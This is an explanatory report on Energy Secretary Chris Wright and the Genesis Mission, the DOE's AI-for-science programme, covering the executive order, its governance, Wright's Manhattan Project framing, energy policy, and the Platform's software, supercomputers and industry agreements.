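# Chris Wright and the Genesis Mission of the US Department of Energy

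## What is the Genesis Mission, and who is in charge of it?

The Genesis Mission is a US government programme to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and told the US Department of Energy (DOE) to build its central shared system, which connects the department's laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data. The same day, in *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), DOE said it aimed to make American research and engineering twice as productive within ten years, and to double their impact. The executive order does not include that figure.

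### The department, its secretary and the energy council

Besides its work on energy supply, DOE maintains the country's nuclear weapons and funds a large share of its basic research in physics, chemistry and materials. Much of this work happens at 17 national laboratories, several of which began in the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Universities and companies run nearly all of them under contract. Outside scientists can apply for time on the labs' large machines, which include X-ray sources, particle accelerators and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. DOE said in its launch release that the Mission could draw on roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technicians.

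Chris Wright, the Energy Secretary, is an engineer who founded Liberty Energy, a Denver company that fractures underground rock to release oil and gas. He ran it until the Senate confirmed him in early February 2025. On 14 February Trump set up the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body that coordinates energy policy, and gave Wright a post on it. "Energy dominance" is the administration's name for producing much more energy at home, mainly from oil, gas, coal and nuclear power.

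The Council's founding order, *Establishing the National Energy Dominance Council* (Federal Register, 2025), makes the Interior Secretary chair and the Energy Secretary vice chair, posts held by Doug Burgum and Wright (The Washington Times, 2025). Seventeen other officials have seats, from the Secretary of State to the US Trade Representative. The Council advises the president on permits, regulation, exports and private investment, and must give him a national strategy for producing more energy. It also had 100 days to recommend steps such as reopening closed power plants, approving gas pipelines to New England and bringing small nuclear reactors online. It has no grant money and no power to make rules. Wright presides only when Burgum is absent and can ask agencies for information only at Burgum's direction, so his power comes mainly from running the Energy Department.

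Wright was still Energy Secretary when he gave the interview in Heatmap News' *Energy Secretary Chris Wright* (2026), published on 25 September. The Energy Secretary is automatically the vice chair, so Wright holds that post only while he is secretary.

### What the order requires

The Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) has the full text of Executive Order 14363. It opens by describing a race for "global technology dominance" in AI and compares the effort needed with the Manhattan Project. The federal government owns what the order describes as the world's largest collection of scientific datasets. DOE is to use them to train scientific foundation models, which are large AI models that researchers can adapt to many tasks within a field, and to create AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little human direction. Trump expects the mission to speed up discovery,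 strengthen national security, "secure energy dominance" and improve the return on public research money.

Wright has to set up and run the shared system, which the order calls the American Science and Security Platform. DOE now also describes it on a page titled *The Genesis Mission Platform*. It has six components:

1. Computing power, from the laboratories' own supercomputers and from secure cloud services, on a scale that can train large models and run simulations.
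2. AI frameworks for modelling and analysis, including agents that explore possible designs, evaluate experiments and automate routine work.
3. Computational tools, such as predictive models, simulations and software that searches for the best design.
4. Foundation models for particular scientific fields.
5. Secure access to data, whether open, government-curated or privately owned, along with synthetic data that DOE's computers generate.
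6. Experimental and production tools, so that AI systems can help to run laboratories and manufacturing.

With the laboratory tools, a model could propose an experiment, a robot could perform it, and the result could go back into the model. Darío Gil, the Department of Energy official who directs the Mission, was referring to this when he spoke of a "closed-loop system" in the department's launch release. But the order requires Wright to provide the six components only "to the maximum extent practicable", and it sets no test for when the Platform is complete.

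Wright also had to list at least 20 national challenges for the Platform to address, in priority domains including advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors and microelectronics. Fission and fusion are the only energy sources among these six, though oil, gas and coal are prominent in the Council's founding order. The Secretary has to review the list every year with the president's science adviser and the other agencies.

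Trump's order leaves DOE to write many of the rules for outside partners. DOE may work with companies and universities through cooperative research agreements, access to its shared facilities or other suitable arrangements. Wright has to write standard contracts that include terms for sharing data and models. He also has to decide who owns the results and who may license or sell them, including inventions produced by AI-directed experiments, but the order sets no deadline for that decision. DOE must vet outsiders before they use the data, models or computers, and they must meet common cybersecurity standards and comply with the law on classified information, privacy and exports.

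Other tasks do have deadlines. Counted from the day Trump signed, they fall as follows:

| Due date | Wright's task |
| --- | --- |
| 23 January 2026 | Send the science adviser a list of at least 20 challenges |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networking resources available from government and industry |
| 24 March 2026 | Identify the first data and models to use, and plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and companies securely |
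| 22 July 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities that could run AI-directed experiments |
| 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability of the Platform |
| 24 November 2026 | Send the president the first annual report |

Nearly all of these deadlines are for paperwork. The exception is the August deadline, by which Wright must "seek to" demonstrate the capability for at least one challenge, if money is available. It is also the most loosely worded. The order doesn't require DOE to publish any of the documents, so outsiders can't easily check whether they were on time. DOE published its first list of challenges on 12 February 2026, in *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026). That was 20 days after the list was due at the White House, but Wright could have sent it there on time and published it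 later. In any case, the science adviser had a further 30 days to review and expand the list.

At a trade show in January, Gil, the mission's director, promised results "on an ongoing basis", according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*. Soon afterwards, he said his teams were on track to meet the coming deadlines, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026). He was assessing his own programme, and most of the deadlines had not yet arrived.

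The annual report is the order's main means of holding DOE to account. Wright has to cover six headings:

- the Platform's status and capabilities
- progress in connecting the laboratories and other research partners
- users, including students and their training
- research results, including "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies"
- partnerships with companies and any products that follow
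- further legal powers or help from other agencies that the Mission needs

None of the headings calls for a measure of scientific productivity, the very thing DOE has promised to double.

By early December 2026, no one seems to have announced that Wright had sent the first report. On the due date, DOE published a fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), that lists achievements. It reports 33 challenges, up from 26, and 20 participating agencies. The fact sheet is separate from the report, which must go to the president through his science adviser and his budget director. Wright may have sent the report without announcing it, but if so, nobody outside government can yet compare it with the six headings.

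### Who holds which power

Trump divided the leadership of the Mission, although DOE's press releases describe it as "led by" the department. Wright is responsible for carrying out the Mission "within DOE", where he sets priorities and decides how the department's resources fit into the Platform. He has no authority over the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health or any other agency outside DOE that funds research.

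The Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, the president's science adviser, has "general leadership" of the Mission across the government. Michael Kratsios held that post at the launch and also directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025). The adviser works through the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body on which the research agencies sit. He issues guidance, adds other agencies' proposals to Wright's list of challenges, coordinates joint funding competitions and fellowships, and looks for partners abroad. His role is to coordinate the other agencies, which keep their own budgets and legal duties. The order calls for them to align their AI work with the Mission only as far as the law allows.

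Gil runs the Mission day to day. The order let Wright delegate this work to a senior political appointee, and Wright chose Gil on the day of the launch. Gil had been IBM's director of research before he became DOE's Under Secretary for Science. In that post he already ran the largest federal sponsor of basic research in the physical sciences, according to the Council on Competitiveness profile *Hon. Darío Gil*. He told FedScoop that he was "responsible and accountable for the success of the mission", and that nobody could micromanage work on such a scale. He was still in charge a year later, when Zhang (2026) interviewed him for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

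Gil has no authority over the three laboratories that design and maintain nuclear weapons (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia), which have some of the government's most powerful computers. They belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration, a largely self-governing part of DOE headed by Brandon Williams. Williams endorsed the Mission at its launch, but he and Gil both report to Wright, so Wright is the only official in the department who can settle a dispute between its civilian and weapons sides.

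The Genesis order does not mention the National Energy Dominance Council and gives it no role in the Mission. The two do overlap in people and aims. Wright is the Council's vice chair, and Kratsios has a seat on it through his other job as director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Genesis order names energy dominance as a goal, and the Council's founding order gives leading the world in AI as a reason to produce more energy. Wright argues for the two as a single agenda, but being vice chair gives him no authority over the Mission beyond what he has as Energy Secretary.

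### What the order cannot do

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. The president can use one to direct how DOE uses the money and powers it already has, but only Congress can approve new money. McKenzie noted the day after the signing that this order commits no new money. The whole order is "subject to the availability of appropriations", and six clauses repeat the condition, including those on the August demonstration, the funding competitions and the fellowships. DOE has paid for most of the Mission out of its regular annual budget, as IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* explains.

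The order also creates no rights enforceable in court. If Wright misses a deadline, no laboratory or company can sue him for it. A university that DOE shuts out of the Platform would have to sue under some other law. The president can press Wright to deliver, and Congress can do so through hearings and budgets, but the system's intended users cannot.

A later president can also revoke the order with a signature. In June 2026, Gil told Axios, for its profile *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, that the work would last only if Congress voted more money for research and development and passed a bipartisan law to make the Mission permanent. He said he was in "very active discussions" with members of both chambers.

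Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, introduced the GENESIS Act (H.R. 6360) in the House of Representatives on 2 December 2025, eight days after Trump signed the order. His office's press release, *Rep. Kennedy Introduces GENESIS Act to Accelerate Scientific Discovery Through Artificial Intelligence*, says the bill would "codify" the order, which means giving its text the force of a statute. The American Institute of Physics' record of the bill, *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act*, lists two Republican co-sponsors and no Democrats. The bill went to the House science committee and does not seem to have moved since. *GENESIS Act*, a page on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup, lists no hearings or amendments.

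The act would solve only one of Gil's two problems. A later president could no longer cancel the Mission alone, but Congress would still have to vote the funds separately, because a statute that repeats the order would also repeat its conditions about money. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that Gil was still asking for those funds in November 2026. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses, and a member of the next Congress would have to reintroduce it.

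## Why does Wright call AI a second Manhattan Project, and what has it to do with energy?

Wright began comparing AI with the Manhattan Project almost nine months before Trump signed the Genesis order. He meant the whole contest with China to build the most capable AI, which the Mission later became part of. He argues that the United States has the companies, scientists and money to win, and that only a shortage of electricity could stop it.

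### Where the phrase came from

Others had compared AI to the Manhattan Project before Wright did. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) later estimated what such a programme could achieve.

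Wright made the comparison on 28 February 2025, in his first month as secretary, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Workers at the nearby Y-12 plant had enriched uranium for the bomb. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," Wright said, according to the Nashville radio station WPLN, and he named China as the rival. He was visiting during a day-long event at which more than 1,000 scientists tried out the latest AI models, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. In a written statement in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), he said the country would win the AI race, "but first, we must unleash our energy dominance".

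In a March speech, Wright called AI "an energy-intensive manufacturing industry", a line quoted in *Energy secretary ominously brags that AI is Manhattan Project 2*, a hostile post on the left-wing site Daily Kos. In July he wrote on X that "the AI race is the second Manhattan project". Trump announced $92 billion of private investment in data centers and energy the same day, according to The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*.

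Trump's order makes a milder comparison, describing an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which is a claim about how hard the government should try. In the Department of Energy's launch release (2025), Wright also cited the Apollo moon programme as a precedent.

By spring 2026 Wright was making the case for the Genesis Mission mainly in terms of energy. *Powering the Next American Century*, the chip company NVIDIA's account of his appearance at a Washington technology fair, doesn't mention the Manhattan Project. Asked what success would look like after 12 months, Wright named practical results in fusion, materials and connections to the power grid. Some of his supporters in Congress had gone further than he did, telling him in April that the Mission "goes well beyond the Manhattan Project and Apollo missions" (Office of Rep. Wittman, *Letter to Secretary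 Wright in Support of the Genesis Mission*, 2026).

### The argument in steps

Wright gave a fuller version in September 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With U.S. Secretary of Energy Chris Wright* (2025). It has three premises:

1. AI will change the balance of power among nations, because it has "massive national defense and national security ramifications".
2. The US is in a race. If China got meaningfully ahead, Wright said, America would become "the secondary nation of the planet".
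3. Electricity sets the pace, since the US already has everything else it needs.

If all three are true, decisions about power plants and grids are also decisions about AI, and Wright's two jobs become one.

Wright's argument depends mostly on the third premise, which he supported with numbers. He said that when he took office, power companies planned to close 100 gigawatts of generating capacity within five years and build only 22. That is a net loss of 78 gigawatts, when he believes the country must add at least 100 to stay ahead of China. But he was counting only "firm" plants, which can run whatever the weather. *Can the Grid Keep Up With AI?* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) reports that DOE's own grid study of July 2025 expected 104 gigawatts to close by 2030 and 209 to open. Total capacity would then grow by 105 gigawatts, and Wright gets a net loss only by leaving out all new capacity except the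 22 firm gigawatts.

Lyons-Burt also reports a June 2026 projection by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that data centers will use between 9.5% and 15% of US electricity by 2030, up from about 4.5%. But power may not be the only obstacle. Berg and Ho calculated that a national project with 27 million advanced chips would need 7.4 gigawatts. Gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply that much, so they expected chips to run short before power did. Although their estimate assumes a government able to commandeer electricity for a single giant project, while Wright has to consider a whole industry, it suggests that he overstates the point.

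### How well the comparison fits

The comparison is partly literal, since Los Alamos and Oak Ridge both date from the wartime project. The Manhattan Project also relied on companies. The historian Alex Wellerstein describes the bomb as the work of soldiers, civilian officials, academic scientists and industrial contractors (Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*). Most of the money went on factories. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, Oak Ridge took about 63% of it and Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, about 4%. Wright's talk of construction and power plants is therefore closer to the history than the popular picture of a few brilliant physicists. But it fits the AI industry's building boom better than the Genesis Mission, which is a research programme.

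The two efforts differ most in their goals. Wartime engineers had one device to build, and they knew it worked when it exploded in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. DOE's first list for the Mission had 26 challenges, and no single test could show whether it has met them all. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* identified this problem in 2009, when politicians wanted a Manhattan Project for energy, and added that the government was the bomb's only customer, while new energy technology has to sell on the open market.

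Another objection has weakened since 2019. That year, Martin and Halina pointed out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that physicists understood nuclear fission before the wartime project began. They argued that nobody had a comparable theory of intelligence, so a crash programme in AI would be a much riskier investment. Engineers have since built very capable systems without one. Martin and Halina also accepted that narrower AI projects could have clear tests of success, and much of the Mission's work is of that kind.

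Roosevelt's officials hid the Manhattan Project from nearly all of Congress. Wellerstein notes that this also hid the overruns, as a $400 million estimate grew to about $2 billion. Trump launched Genesis publicly, and Gil has to ask Congress openly for money. But the Mission can't be fully open, because some of its data and computers belong to the weapons laboratories. In *The Genesis Mission*, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warn that models trained on sensitive federal data could leak knowledge with military uses. They found no framework in the order for balancing security against openness.

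Authority is also more scattered. General Leslie Groves managed the wartime project for the Army, whereas Wright shares the Mission with the science adviser and cannot command other agencies. The CSIS analysts note that the US is attempting this in peacetime, without emergency powers, and warn that invoking the Manhattan Project is no substitute for the slow work of reforming American research institutions. Zhang Zhipeng, in *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, goes further and describes Washington as a customer queuing for technology that it neither controls nor understands. That description is too strong, because the department has its own laboratories, supercomputers and data, but companies do build the leading AI models.

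The Congressional Research Service estimates that the wartime Manhattan Project cost $22 billion in 2008 dollars, or a little over $30 billion today, since consumer prices have risen by roughly half. Brookings' total of $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars comes to more than $40 billion today because Brookings converted wartime prices differently. Both figures understate the size of the effort relative to the economy of the time. Spending peaked at 0.4% of national income, which Berg and Ho equate to about $122 billion a year in 2025. In early 2026, Gil declined to tell FedScoop what he expected the Genesis Mission to cost.

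### Objections to the race

Wright asks his audiences to imagine a world in which Germany had built the atomic bomb first. But Wellerstein explains that Germany never committed the people or money to a production programme, so American scientists were racing a rival that had barely started. The project continued after the German threat had gone, with Japan as the new target. Wellerstein would accept another Manhattan Project only if the danger were as great as that of a Nazi bomb.

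China is a much more serious competitor in AI than Germany was in nuclear weapons. The CSIS analysts judge that it matches or beats the US in some areas of scientific publishing, research facilities and training. But they describe a long competition in many fields, while Wright's argument depends on something closer to a single race whose loser can't catch up. Martin and Halina think AI has more in common with the electrical grid than with the Manhattan Project, because private companies built the grid piecemeal and governments learned to regulate it as it spread. Li Yan, who heads a technology security institute in Beijing, similarly argues that concentrating resources on a single breakthrough doesn't suit AI (Li (2025), in *America's Genesis Mission*).

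Some critics accept the race but reject the comparison. An article in The National Interest (2025) argues that it misunderstands the wartime project and that China is the country applying that project's lessons. Others worry about what racing does to science. In Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, Eric Ross, a doctoral candidate in history, calls instead for an international effort to demilitarise technology. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* criticises Trump for choosing a weapons programme as his model when he could have chosen the Human Genome Project. Martin and Halina do see one real likeness. Physicists at the University of Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb in war, but officials used it anyway, and Martin and Halina expect AI researchers to have as little say.

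Gil has a different complaint. He told FedScoop that discussion of the Mission was "sometimes" too narrow, or "overly centric on the AI", when the point was to use AI *for* science and engineering. He said he doesn't tell physicists that AI is the most important thing in the world, and that he regards it as their newest instrument. Gil was speaking of coverage in general and did not mention Wright, but Wright's second Manhattan Project is a race for AI itself, while Gil's Mission would succeed or fail by its science. Wellerstein suggests the Human Genome Project as one possible alternative model, though he notes that it has detractors. It suits Gil's version well because it brought government laboratories, universities and companies together for years, and its main product was better tools for other scientists.

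### Power for AI, and AI for power

Wright said at the technology fair that over 20 years the US had tripled its oil production and doubled its natural gas production but barely increased its supply of electricity, the form of energy AI needs most. He expects AI, in turn, to help produce and deliver more power.

Wright's favourite example is fusion. He said that computing power and AI were "hypercharging" research at the laboratories and universities. Ian Buck, an NVIDIA vice president who appeared with him, described a model that DOE researchers can ask questions, trained on 1.5 million physics papers and then on 100,000 about fusion. Wright also promised faster grid connection studies, which engineers must do to check how each new plant or large customer would affect the network. These studies can take years, and he said AI would cut that to "weeks or hours". Faster studies would remove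 one cause of delay, but someone would still have to build the lines and power plants.

Nuclear fission is another priority domain in the Genesis order. By early June 2026, one small reactor in a DOE programme, built by Antares Nuclear, had reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction. At Liberty, Wright also led an investment in Fervo Energy, a company working on geothermal energy, which draws on underground heat, according to Heatmap News' *Transcript* (2026). NVIDIA's account of his argument doesn't cover what AI could do for geothermal power.

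The second half of this loop may come too late for data centers, which need power before 2030. Wright told the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2025 that small reactors were five or six years from supplying the grid. Commercial fusion does not yet exist. At the same event, he said natural gas is "what's going to power our datacenters", and he was using emergency powers to stop coal plants from closing.

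### Power policies outside the Mission

DOE has pursued several policies to supply that power. They are separate from the Genesis Mission and have their own legal powers or budgets. Their results don't show whether AI is speeding up science.

In July 2025 DOE chose four of its own sites for private data centers with their own power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Wright called this "a bold step to accelerate the next Manhattan Project". Lyons-Burt reports that two of the sites had named partners by October 2026. At Savannah River, the contractor Amentum was negotiating a lease for a one-gigawatt data center with about two gigawatts of generation, first from gas and later from nuclear.

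Wright also asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power markets, to speed up connections for very large customers. On 18 June 2026 the commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for such customers or change them, according to the Department of Energy (2026). These orders opened six cases but did not themselves change any operator's rules.

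The other two measures fund the grid. In July DOE completed a $3.26 billion loan for roughly 100 transmission projects in Texas (Patteson, 2026, *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*). In September it announced nearly $2 billion for 31 projects in 26 states, which it expects to add more than 23 gigawatts of capacity, enough for 16 million homes (PBS News, 2026, *Energy Department will spend nearly $2 billion to squeeze more electricity*). That would be close to a quarter of the 100 gigawatts Wright wants, though he asked for firm power plants and these projects are meant to get more out of the existing grid.

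### Do data centers raise electricity prices?

Wright told the technology fair that building power plants and data centers was "the mechanism to lower the cost of electricity", though many Americans fear that data centers will raise their bills. The economic case for his claim is sound under some conditions. Much of what customers pay covers the fixed costs of poles, wires and plants, which stay the same however much power is used. A large new customer can share those costs and lower everyone else's portion, provided it also pays for whatever the utility has to build to serve it.

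If demand grows faster than supply, prices rise. Wright described the same relationship for oil and gas at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said that prices fall when production grows and demand does not. The Berkeley researchers expect data centers to account for more than 40% of the growth in electricity demand over the next five years. The administration evidently takes the risk of higher prices seriously. In January 2026 Wright, Burgum and several state governors appeared at the White House for an announcement on data centers and electricity, which the journalist Josh Siegel described on Columbia Energy Exchange (2026). DOE also praised the June orders on grid connections for "preventing unjust cost shifts onto existing customers".

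Wright blames past price rises on climate policy. He said at the Council that under Obama and Biden prices rose 30% while electricity production did not grow, because utilities closed coal plants and added wind, solar and batteries. Those figures fit his view that growth spreads costs, but on their own they can't show which policy or fuel price was responsible. Democrats blame Trump, as Senator Martin Heinrich and Jennifer Granholm, Wright's predecessor, did in August in the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Ranking Member Heinrich and Energy Secretary Granholm Interview with Heatmap News* (2026). At a House hearing in June, Wright said Democratic policies were "a larger factor in energy prices today than the Iran conflict". *Takeaways from Chris Wright’s fiery Hill appearance* (2026), posted by the office of Rep. Amo, who questioned him, describes shouting and swearing but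 gives no estimate of how much each cause added to bills.

Wright was gentler with the public. At an Amazon Web Services conference at the end of June, he said "there's nothing wrong" with data center critics and that he wanted to win their "hearts and minds", according to *US Energy Secretary says 'there's nothing wrong' with data centre critics* (Combs, 2026). He has had limited success in New York, which Heatmap News reported was the first state to pass a moratorium on data centers.

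Wright's opposition to wind power is the hardest part of his position to defend. If a shortage of electricity could make the US lose the most important race of the century, it is odd to hold back a source of electricity. In 2025 the administration stopped work on Revolution Wind, a project off Rhode Island that was 80% complete, and a member of the audience at the Council asked Wright why. He called the question legitimate and cited fisheries, whales and air defence. His main argument against wind and solar in general was reliability. On a very cold day in January 2025, wind, solar and batteries together supplied less than 3% of the power at peak demand on the mid-Atlantic grid. Sources that are missing at the peak "don't really provide any value to the grid", he said. That is a good reason to keep other plants available, but wind still has value because gas plants can burn less fuel whenever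 turbines run.

Robinson Meyer of Heatmap News pressed Wright on the subject again in September 2026, in an interview whose headline was about why wind isn't part of the "energy dominance" agenda. Pedretti (2026), a listener, summed up Wright's priorities in *Energy Pod Log #5* as gas first, with new nuclear plants as the hedge, and called his reply on wind a "non-answer". A month later the administration approved some wind projects. According to Patteson (2026), in *Trump approves wind projects to win over Democrats on permitting reform*, it was trying to win Democratic votes for a Senate bill to speed up permits.

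## How does the platform work, and what do companies supply?

Wright talks mostly about power plants, but researchers will use the Mission mainly through software that gives them a single point of access to computers, AI models and data that the national laboratories have largely managed separately. The Department of Energy describes the Platform as "one of the most exquisite scientific instruments humans have ever built", but on its main Genesis page, last updated in September 2026, it wrote only that the Mission "is building" the Platform. The evidence better supports the second description.

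### One research task, step by step

A fuel cell project at the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in Colorado illustrates what the Platform is for. Fuel cells usually need an expensive platinum catalyst, which chemists have long tried to replace with iron embedded in carbon. The project, listed on NLR's *Genesis Mission* page, aims to make such an iron catalyst at low temperature, with AI agents directing the synthesis. NLR doesn't describe the team's workflow there, so the steps below are inferred from what DOE showed in a July 2026 demonstration and what Gil told Congress in December 2025.

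1. **Signing in.** A chemist logs in with her own institution's account, which the Platform accepts in place of a separate account at each laboratory.
2. **Choosing a model.** She picks an AI model from the Model Access Gateway and generates a key, a code that lets her software use the model. She doesn't have to arrange a purchase.
3. **Connecting data and tools.** The model can now search laboratory datasets and call simulation agents. DOE built these links with the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to other software, so she can also add tools of her own.
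4. **Running simulations.** The workflow reserves time on a supercomputer, waits for the results and analyses them. For a catalyst, it might compare different temperatures and amounts of iron.
5. **Running an experiment.** The workflow starts a real synthesis, and the measurements go back to the model, which picks the next recipe to try.

FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals* reports that Gil told the House science committee DOE already had workflows that did the last two steps, which he said had been "like science fiction". The July demonstration concentrated on the first three. DOE therefore seems to have all five steps in some form, but it does not appear to have published an example of an outside team going through them all.

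The fifth step also requires a laboratory that software can operate. Wright visited Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in December 2025 to announce an "autonomous-capable" system for experiments on microbes that live without oxygen (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*).

The third step, preparing the data, may be the slowest to get right. The laboratories have decades of measurements, but researchers recorded them for their own purposes, and a model can't learn much from a file that lacks units or instrument settings. Gil told Congress that DOE would have to go "discipline by discipline and field by field" to prepare the data. Nearly a year later, he told Wilkinson that the work still required "a huge amount of effort".

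### The science cloud and the models consortium

Two groups drawn mainly from the laboratories are building much of the Platform, and DOE funded both in December 2025 as part of $320 million in AI awards. The first, the American Science Cloud, hosts AI models and scientific data and distributes them to researchers. It is mainly a layer of software over existing data centers. DOE slides from March 2026 list 17 initial infrastructure partners, including the supercomputing centers at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Berkeley, DOE's high-speed research network, and a virtual copy of a fusion experiment that General Atomics operates in San Diego. The cloud's software is meant to catalog data and models, move files between sites, schedule large computing jobs and control access.

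The second group is the Transformational AI Models Consortium, for which Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, received the award. It is meant to build and deploy "self-improving" AI models for several fields of science and engineering. The early work is less autonomous than that term suggests. Congress had provided $150 million for steps towards such models in a 2025 law, and Zhang reports that this meant mainly cleaning and preparing data. The consortium's teams also write reusable software for testing models and coordinating agents, and the scientists working on the national challenges can adapt this software.

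Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*, points out that the platform's design resembles FASST, a 2024 DOE initiative under President Biden that also promised to coordinate the laboratories' supercomputers and combine their datasets.

### The July demonstration and the August deadline

DOE showed the Platform to a full room at the Capital Hilton in Washington on 22 July 2026. After several delays and false starts, the audience watched a pre-recorded video, which slightly disappointed some of them, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). "We have a platform with a capital 'P' here today," said Brian Spears, the Mission's technical director. Jens Dilling, director of the Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility, whose staff had built parts of the Platform, called it "very impressive".

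Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge told FedScoop that her colleagues had spent months on the single sign-on, which was an administrative problem as well as a technical one. The laboratories have different operators and security rules, and without a common login an agent could not easily take data from one laboratory and run a simulation at another.

DOE can argue that it met the order's 21 August deadline for demonstrating the Platform on at least one national challenge, because it showed its video of an early version 30 days before. But it has not publicly established that the Platform was working on a challenge by the deadline. DOE does not seem to have declared an initial operating capability when it showed the video or since, and FedScoop's report doesn't connect the video with any particular challenge. The 278 research teams that DOE announced on the day it showed the video did not yet have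 access.

### The supercomputers

The Platform can use DOE's existing supercomputers, including Frontier at Oak Ridge, Aurora at Argonne and Perlmutter at Lawrence Berkeley. DOE is adding more with private companies. Most of their computing power comes from GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once, which engineers use to train and run AI models.

| Machine | Site | Main suppliers | GPUs | Status in early December 2026 |
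| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lux | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | AMD, HPE | More than 4,000 AMD MI355X | Running |
| Equinox | Argonne, Illinois | NVIDIA, Oracle | 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | Due in 2026; no sign that it is running |
| Solstice | Argonne, Illinois | NVIDIA, Oracle | 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | No delivery date found |
| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley, California | Dell, NVIDIA | NVIDIA Vera Rubin, number unclear | Due by the end of 2026; no sign that it is running |
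| Discovery | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | AMD, HPE | AMD MI430X, number unclear | Due in 2028 |

Lux, Equinox and Solstice should have about 114,000 GPUs between them, but only Lux's 4,000 or so are known to be working. Most of the promised capacity depends on Solstice, which had no delivery date when DOE ordered it, according to ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox*. The same article estimated that Equinox would arrive in the first half of 2026, while the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* promised only that it would come in 2026. On 24 November, the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) listed only one new machine, Lux, for the Mission's first year, so Equinox seems to have missed at least the earlier date.

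Doudna is also due this year. Dell and DOE said they aimed to deliver a supercomputer by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission*. The article doesn't name the machine, but the description fits Doudna. HPE will build two more machines, Mission and Vision, at Los Alamos with NVIDIA chips, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

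Lux was later than planned. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* gave early 2026 as the date, but AMD later described it as still under construction and expected funded projects to start on it in October. In November it entered the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers in 14th place, with 220 quadrillion calculations a second. The ranking uses high-precision arithmetic, which many simulations need. AI training can use much less precise arithmetic, and Lux's rated speed for that is about 60 times its rated speed for simulation.

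Genesis researchers get only half of the time on Lux, a machine that Oak Ridge National Laboratory runs for DOE and whose cost AMD shares. The other half is for paid use, and AMD will use some of it for development and testing and offer some to new partners. The smallest purchase is equivalent to six months on about 40 of the machine's roughly 500 nodes, each with eight GPUs. If DOE divided the Genesis half equally among the Mission's 297 research projects, each would get the equivalent of about five GPUs running all year. Not every project needs Lux, and older machines can take some of the work, but researchers who want to train large models will have to compete for time.

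AMD puts the combined public and private investment in Lux and Discovery at $1 billion. Neither AMD nor Oak Ridge gives the government's share in its description of the machines.

### What the companies have agreed to

Wright, Gil and Kratsios met industry representatives at the White House on 18 December 2025, and DOE announced agreements with 24 organisations the same day. The organisations included the chip makers NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle, and the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Kratsios called the agreements "24 new research partnerships". They were memorandums of understanding with organisations that the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) describes as "interested in collaborating".

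A memorandum of understanding normally records what two parties hope to do together. It seldom obliges a company to supply anything or the government to buy anything, and any specific project needs a further contract. Some clauses, such as those on confidentiality, can be binding, but DOE does not seem to have published the texts. Some signatories already had projects with the laboratories, while others had only answered a public request for information. The number of agreements is therefore a poor guide to how much work companies are doing.

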